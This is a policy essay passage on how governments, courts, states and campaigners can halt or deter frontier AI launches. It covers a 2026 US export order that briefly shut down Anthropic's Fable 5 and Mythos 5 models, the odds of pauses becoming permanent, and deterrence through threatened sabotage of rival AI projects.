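Most steps that interveners can take are weaker or slower than a launch. Opponents of a licensing law like the MONITOR Act have months to object, and developers can ignore a protest. Government orders and attacks by states are the exceptions, because a few people can decide on either overnight.

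### The order of 12 June 2026

The American government issued such an order in June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic reportedly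 had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the flaw was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same.

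Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. If they were right, the order was a mistaken veto. One official had imposed it based on one company's report, without publishing evidence that others could check.

After two weeks, on 26 June, the government began to relax its order by letting more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. The order took effect within hours and was easy to reverse because Anthropic still had the models and had only stopped answering requests. If Anthropic had published the weights, a letter to the company would have achieved very little.

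### What the order cost

Anthropic said the order had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. One customer, Legion, makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said it could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was asking a court for help, so it had every reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms.

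Some effects outlasted the order. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to cooperate with the government on future models, and that Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers took the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI. Rasser fears that sudden shutdowns will push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable.

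The damage to Anthropic itself seems to have been modest. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the ban had lowered the chance of Anthropic going public by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. The shares began trading in November 2026, earlier than FutureSearch's central estimate. But Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus listed government action as a threat to the business.

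The order's effect on safety is harder to judge. The new filter improves safety, but only slightly if the technique was as harmless as Anthropic says. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a writer who supports government oversight of AI argued that the shutdown had not improved safety at all, because such models also help defenders. The order also barred foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein warned that controls of this kind could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

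### Who could challenge it

Anthropic publicly disputed the order but obeyed it and negotiated. Legion was the first to go to court, on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers.

There was a serious legal case against treating access to a hosted model as an export. Users receive only the model's answers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as releasing the technology. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible legal basis, at least for controlling dangerous answers, but doubted that it covered all foreign access.

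Legion dropped its suit once access returned, so no court settled the question. Its lawyer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Reversing the order quickly limited the damage, but it also spared the government a ruling, which makes it easier to issue another such order.

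Courts can act in time when someone with a strong claim persists. Anthropic sued over an earlier measure, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The judge blocked the label while the case continued and eventually ruled for the company, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Export controls may be harder to fight. Moloney (2025) points out that judges have only limited power to review Commerce's list of restricted foreign companies, which also rests on claims about national security.

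The Atlantic Council's article proposes requiring the government to produce a written finding of broad and continuing harm before issuing an emergency order. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The June order lasted only 19 days, so the time limit would not have shortened it, but Anthropic could have contested a written finding. Rasser would add milder remedies. For a narrow flaw like the one Amazon reported, an agency might require a repair and closer monitoring while leaving the model running.

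### When stopping becomes permanent

The June order ended quickly partly because both sides wanted it to, but a larger intervention might never end. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and no president ordered the ban's repeal until 2025. The pause on recombinant DNA research, by contrast, lasted about a year. The biologists who had agreed to it wanted to get back to work, whereas officials enforcing a worldwide ban on superintelligence would owe their jobs and powers to the ban.

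The rule for ending a ban matters too. Suppose five powers independently judge whether a ban is still needed, with the usual errors. If all five must agree to lift it, a ban that is no longer needed stays in place 58% of the time. If all five must agree to renew it, a ban that is still needed lapses 58% of the time. With a majority vote, either mistake happens only 3% of the time.

A pause may also give a less careful developer the lead, and the more careful one may never regain it. This is most likely when a government stops a single company, as in June, because its rivals can carry on. Anthropic was still among the leading developers after being stopped for nineteen days, but it might have lost that position if the stop had lasted two years.

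Even a pause that ends on time can do harm, as Bostrom fears a badly run moratorium would. Chips would probably keep improving during the pause, so developers might make a sudden leap when it ended and have less time to study each new system. The Atlantic Council's article also warns that companies may stop telling the government about flaws if reporting one can lead to an order against the company.

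### Whether a launch can wait

Supporters of a pause reply that a delayed launch can still take place later, while extinction is final. This difference grows when people face the same decision repeatedly. Suppose that a good launch comes up once a year, any of five interveners can veto it, and their errors are independent from year to year. The chance that they block it is 58% in the first year, but the chance that they block it in all three of the first three years is only 19%. The chance that at least one of five developers makes a harmful launch instead rises from 58% in the first year to 93% within three years.

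Undoing a mistaken decision to block a launch depends on the interveners reconsidering it. If they repeat the same error every year, they will block the launch for as long as they hold power.

The reply also concerns humanity as a whole rather than each individual, since a person who dies during a pause gets no second chance. Even if an immediate launch would prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths a year, removing a 10% risk of extinction would justify a delay of up to 13 years. So extinction deserves a great deal of weight, but not enough to justify an unlimited delay.

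A pause that might never end is harder to defend. Let a successful launch be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let v be the value of a world that never builds superintelligence. If pausing cuts the risk of extinction from x to y but has a chance k of becoming permanent, and the delay itself costs nothing, pausing is better when

k < (x − y) / (1 − y − v)

Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. If never launching were as bad as extinction (v = 0), the pause would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 5%. If v were 0.5, the limit would be 11%. If v were above 0.9, the pause would be worthwhile even if it were certain to become permanent. So two people who agree about every risk can still disagree about a ban because one of them is happier with the world as it is.

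Even an entrenched ban could be repealed, because people who think it is a mistake would still be alive to argue against it, unlike the people killed by a mistaken launch.

### Superintelligence Strategy

Some interventions are as hard to reverse as a launch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter one another from using AI to seek dominance, because a state won't try if it expects its rivals to disable the project. A state that rushed to build superintelligence might keep control and dominate its rivals, or lose control and endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so they would have a strong reason to disable the project before it was finished.

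Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the major powers' position. The threats range from covert sabotage to open military attack. They want states to state in advance which actions would provoke which response, to make a misunderstanding less likely. They also recommend keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening each country's economy and chip supply.

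The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas here a state threatens to strike over what a project might become. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that such a strike has to come before the system is complete. If rivals could still deter its owner afterwards, the system would not have given the owner a decisive advantage. The attacker therefore always acts on a forecast of what the system will become.

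### The bidder or the attacker?

A state that bids for dominance through AI fits the critics' description of a unilateral actor. But it has time to reconsider, because building the AI system takes months or years. During that time, rivals can object, and the state can stop or let in inspectors.

A state that attacks a rival's project is also acting unilaterally. This kind of deterrence lets any capable state veto a project. If five rivals separately judge a harmless project, with the usual errors, the chance that at least one attacks it is again 58%.

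States could easily make this error. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A rival would have to guess what a large data centre was for. In another paper, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power or protect its owner from retaliation. If Fearon is right, a state that attacked to save its nuclear deterrent would risk war to prevent a loss that was never going to happen.

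The main objection to the strategy is that an attack could escalate. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war, but the other side may not share that expectation. Even a successful attack might only delay the project, so the attacker would have to repeat it. If each attack carried a 5% risk of starting a major war, ten would carry a risk of about 40%. Covert sabotage looks safer, but Mueller notes that it may be hard to tell who was responsible, which weakens the threat of retaliation that would otherwise discourage it.

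Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that the aim is to make attacks unnecessary, just as nuclear deterrence has so far prevented nuclear war. A threat that works harms nobody, and a state can withdraw it. But the threat works only if states will carry it out when someone ignores it, and a war between nuclear powers could be as final as a failed launch.

Which state is acting unilaterally depends largely on what other states have accepted. A state that keeps racing after most others have objected imposes its own judgement on them. If a rival then attacks without wider support, both are acting unilaterally. A state that enforces an agreement others have joined has a better claim to act on their behalf, although the danger of escalation is no smaller. Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement that states can verify, because they think states aware of these dangers would race only if they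 expected others to.

### Violence by campaigners

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between states and individuals. In a 2023 essay in *Time* he proposed an international moratorium on large training runs and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a data centre that violated it, even at some risk of war. But he has said that violence by individuals would not work.

The main protest groups reject violence as well. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, tells people at its demonstrations to stay peaceful. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, calls itself a non-violent movement.

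Apart from the moral case against it, violence by a campaigner has the features that call most strongly for restraint: one person can decide on it in secret, nobody else may get the chance to object, and a killing cannot be undone. It would also be a poor way to stop a launch, because the victim's colleagues and rivals could still build the system. People who oppose the launch peacefully would get much of the blame.
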